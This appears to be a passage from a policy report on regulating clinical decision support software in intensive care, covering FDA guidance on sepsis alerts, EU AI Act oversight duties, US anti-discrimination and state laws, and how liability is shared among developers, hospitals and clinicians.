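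| Vital signs | May be a pattern, depending on how often staff or devices measure them | Separate routine readings are generally not a pattern |
| A sepsis alert | Device | Device |

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept one answer uncritically than a list of options. It cited only a 2004 aerospace conference paper on automation bias. The sepsis experiment with 228 physicians gives this reasoning little support, since physicians made no better decisions with several options than with a single recommendation. The 2026 version of the guidance drops the claim about single answers but still warns that urgency makes automation bias worse.

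Critics had attacked the 2022 version as stricter than the Act. They included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point about urgency, because the third criterion doesn't mention time. Urgency fits better under the fourth, since a clinician needs time to review anything independently.

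The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for revisions of this size and quotes FDA commissioner Martin Makary as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency published the revision on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover references to urgent decisions under the third criterion. The FDA's slides for its March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), confirm that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

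For urgent tools, the revision therefore changes the FDA's reasoning but not the result. The exception for single outputs matters more. In 2022, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function, although it already declined to enforce the rules for simple scores in routine use. It now extends that leniency to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use the estimate for planning. A similar score for patients leaving intensive care would probably qualify. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care would not qualify.

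Software covered by the exception is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law. The agency also doesn't explain how to decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but doctors can often defend more than one choice. Experienced intensivists disagreed about many sepsis treatment plans, so a supplier would struggle to show that only one was appropriate.

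### A sepsis alert and a ranked list of treatments

Both versions list sepsis alerts as devices. In 2022, the FDA relied on the third criterion, because an alert gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. It now also cites the fourth, reasoning that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert.

A developer might try to avoid this by predicting sepsis further ahead. Mark Sendak, who helped build Sepsis Watch at Duke, raised this idea at the 2022 webinar, asking how many hours or days would be enough. O'Leary replied that the FDA had no single cut-off because the answer depends on the condition and where the patient is. The time available to decide matters more than the time until the event. For example, Kaiser Permanente's ward alert predicts 12 hours ahead, but the nurse has three hours to respond.

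The answers at the March 2026 town hall were just as flexible. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said neither acute care nor an ICU population automatically makes software a device. A prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the fourth criterion, and some alerts can pass if clinicians have time to consider the reasons. This is sensible, but it leaves suppliers a lot of room to argue that their product isn't urgent.

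Hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for several years when FDA guidance classed sepsis alerts as devices in 2022, so a committee shouldn't take wide use as evidence of FDA review. It should ask the supplier for the product's FDA clearance and check that it covers ICU patients. If there is no clearance, the committee should ask which exemption the supplier relies on.

A ranked list of treatments is harder to classify. The FDA says a prioritised list can meet the third criterion. One of its examples of unregulated software analyses a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids. An ICU tool that ranks three plans for fluid and vasopressors could meet all four criteria if doctors use it on the morning round for a stable patient, and if it relies only on that day's blood results and explains its ranking. For a patient like Margaret Kim in the sepsis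 experiment, the same tool would probably fail the fourth criterion because her low blood pressure needs immediate treatment. It would also fail the first if it analysed the continuous signal from her blood-pressure monitor.

The FDA considers whichever of these cases matches the developer's intended use. A developer could describe the tool as a planning aid for ward rounds, but a resident could still use it for a collapsing patient. A committee should compare the developer's stated use with how staff use the tool, and either block urgent use or require the evidence it would expect for a device.

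Meeting the fourth criterion is also weak evidence that human review works. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations. A product could therefore meet the criterion without anyone measuring how often users reject its wrong outputs. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians saw heat maps that accurately showed what a biased model had used, but most of the damage remained.

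### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

American law treats a clinician's ability to review advice as a reason not to regulate the software. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk software to make such review possible. De Lazzaro and colleagues explain that many decision support tools in intensive care count as high-risk because they may influence diagnosis or treatment. Under the Act, a medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

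Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that they be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak requirement, since even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan did not make up for the wrong advice they received. A supplier could add a warning to the screen and claim to have dealt with the problem. But because oversight must be effective, a regulator has grounds to ask for more, such as results from tests with planted errors.

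Under Article 26, the hospital, as the system's "deployer", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These terms cover much of what van de Sande and his co-authors want for a bedside reviewer, except that time isn't listed, though it could count as support. A hospital that gave one remote nurse 120 alerts in a shift would struggle to argue that the nurse had enough support to oversee the tool. The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

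Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. As enacted, it requires developers and deployers to take measures to make their staff sufficiently AI-literate, taking into account their knowledge, training and setting. It does not set a number of training hours or require an examination. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage literacy, so hospitals should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording. Either way, Articles 14 and 26 better describe what a hospital's reviewers must be able to do.

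The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, delayed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The deadline moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. It moved to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage of patients. A European ICU with a sepsis alert therefore has until August 2028 before Article 26 binds it, although medical device law already applies to the alert.

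### American rules for hospitals and clinicians

The FDA's test mainly affects developers, but a federal rule on discrimination applies directly to hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all American hospitals do. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scoring charts as well as neural networks. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

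The rule doesn't ban these inputs. Many ICU risk scores use age because it helps predict death, and removing it could make them less accurate. But a hospital that uses such a score to decide who gets an ICU bed would need to check whether it wrongly gives older patients lower priority.

Checking whether a model uses race as an input would miss some sources of racial bias. MedTech Dive describes research showing that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it in patients with darker skin. At Sutter Health, this error delayed oxygen treatment for Black patients with COVID-19 by hours. A deterioration model could inherit the error from its oxygen readings without using race. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would find the problem only by comparing results between groups of patients.

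State laws on human review vary in what they cover. Three were in force well before December 2026:

| Law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use |
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Health facilities must label clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed them |
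| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Health insurers can't let AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary; a qualified clinician must decide |

The Texas law comes closest to covering bedside decision support, but it concerns records and disclosure and doesn't set a standard for how well the practitioner must check a recommendation. The first California law encourages human review by dropping the label requirement for reviewed messages, which could tempt a busy clinician to approve them after a glance. The second California law concerns payment for care. None of the three gives a nurse the right to override a sepsis alert, so that still depends on the hospital's protocol.

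The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. This would move software from advising to deciding, but introducing a bill does not change current duties. AMIA warns that separate state laws could conflict and lead to inconsistent decisions in similar situations, and it wants consistent, enforceable federal rules instead.

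### Who answers for harm

De Lazzaro and colleagues note that AI has no legal autonomy, so responsibility falls on people and organisations. How it is divided depends on the country, the system's intended use and the degree of human oversight.

In American malpractice cases, courts usually ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same circumstances. Following or rejecting an AI recommendation therefore does not by itself settle whether the clinician was negligent. A resident who gave a large volume of fluid to a patient with obvious heart failure could be liable even if the software had recommended it. A resident who dismissed a sepsis alert after examining the patient and recording a good reason would have a reasonable defence, even if the patient did have sepsis.

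In practice, rejecting an alert may feel more dangerous than following it. The computer records the rejection, so a lawyer can show a jury the exact minute the doctor dismissed the alert, but the jury won't see the many false alerts the doctor rightly dismissed. Some doctors at Duke described a fear of lawsuits, which could lead to a form of automation bias in which doctors treat patients they don't believe have sepsis.

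A hospital can be liable for the negligence of its employees and for its own failures, such as poor training or an unsafe system. The second kind of liability fits AI well, because the hospital chooses the tool, the alert threshold and the number of staff who respond. If an audit showed that a model missed most cases in one group of patients and the hospital told nobody, a patient from that group could argue that the hospital knew of the danger. Avoiding audits would be a poor defence, since the patient could argue that a careful hospital would have audited the model.

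A claim against the developer is often harder. The patient may have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, usually without access to the model. American courts have not always treated software as a product, and the developer can argue that the software only informed a qualified doctor, who made the decision. In the EU, the 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI, so negligence claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law.

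### Blame and control

The strongest complaint about human review is that clinicians can be blamed for decisions they barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the nurses at Duke, called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

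AMIA doubts that clinicians understand algorithms well enough to overrule them. It quotes the researcher van Voorst's point that AI needs human oversight to be labelled "ethical". If clinicians can't provide that oversight, promising it helps sell the software but doesn't make it safer.

The FDA's own reasoning supports the complaint. The agency treats sepsis alerts as devices because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review them independently. Clearance may give a hospital better evidence about the alert, but it doesn't give the nurse more time to review it. If the alert is wrong, a court may still ask why the nurse or doctor didn't catch the error, even though the FDA assumed they probably couldn't.

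The reply is that patients need someone at the bedside who is clearly responsible for them, because people who share responsibility may each leave it to the others. A developer can't see that a patient has a dialysis catheter, and a committee that meets once a month can't stop an infusion. If clinicians could avoid liability by following the software, they would have less reason to refuse an unsafe treatment, as Adam Hart did in Nevada.

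This is a good argument for keeping clinicians responsible for what they can see and do. It doesn't justify blaming them for a fault they had no practical way to find. Responsibility could instead follow control, as in these examples:

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The supplier knew that the model missed sepsis without fever and didn't disclose it | Developer |
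| The hospital copied another hospital's alert threshold without testing it | Hospital |
| One nurse had to review more alerts than anyone could read | Hospital |
| A doctor gave a dangerous dose without examining a patient who was close by | Clinician |

Courts don't necessarily divide blame this way, and real cases will often involve several of these failures at once. AMIA asks policymakers to clarify liability after testing how people and AI work together. That would be better than assuming that whoever clicked "accept" was in control.

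Until they do, hospitals can settle part of the matter in their contracts. A supplier that promises human review as a safeguard should disclose known failures, give notice of updates and accept liability for faults that users could not have detected. The hospital should also record what the clinician saw, how long they had to respond, and how many other alerts were waiting. Without that record, a court or safety review would see only that a qualified person had accepted the output, and would have little way to judge whether that person had a real chance to reject it.
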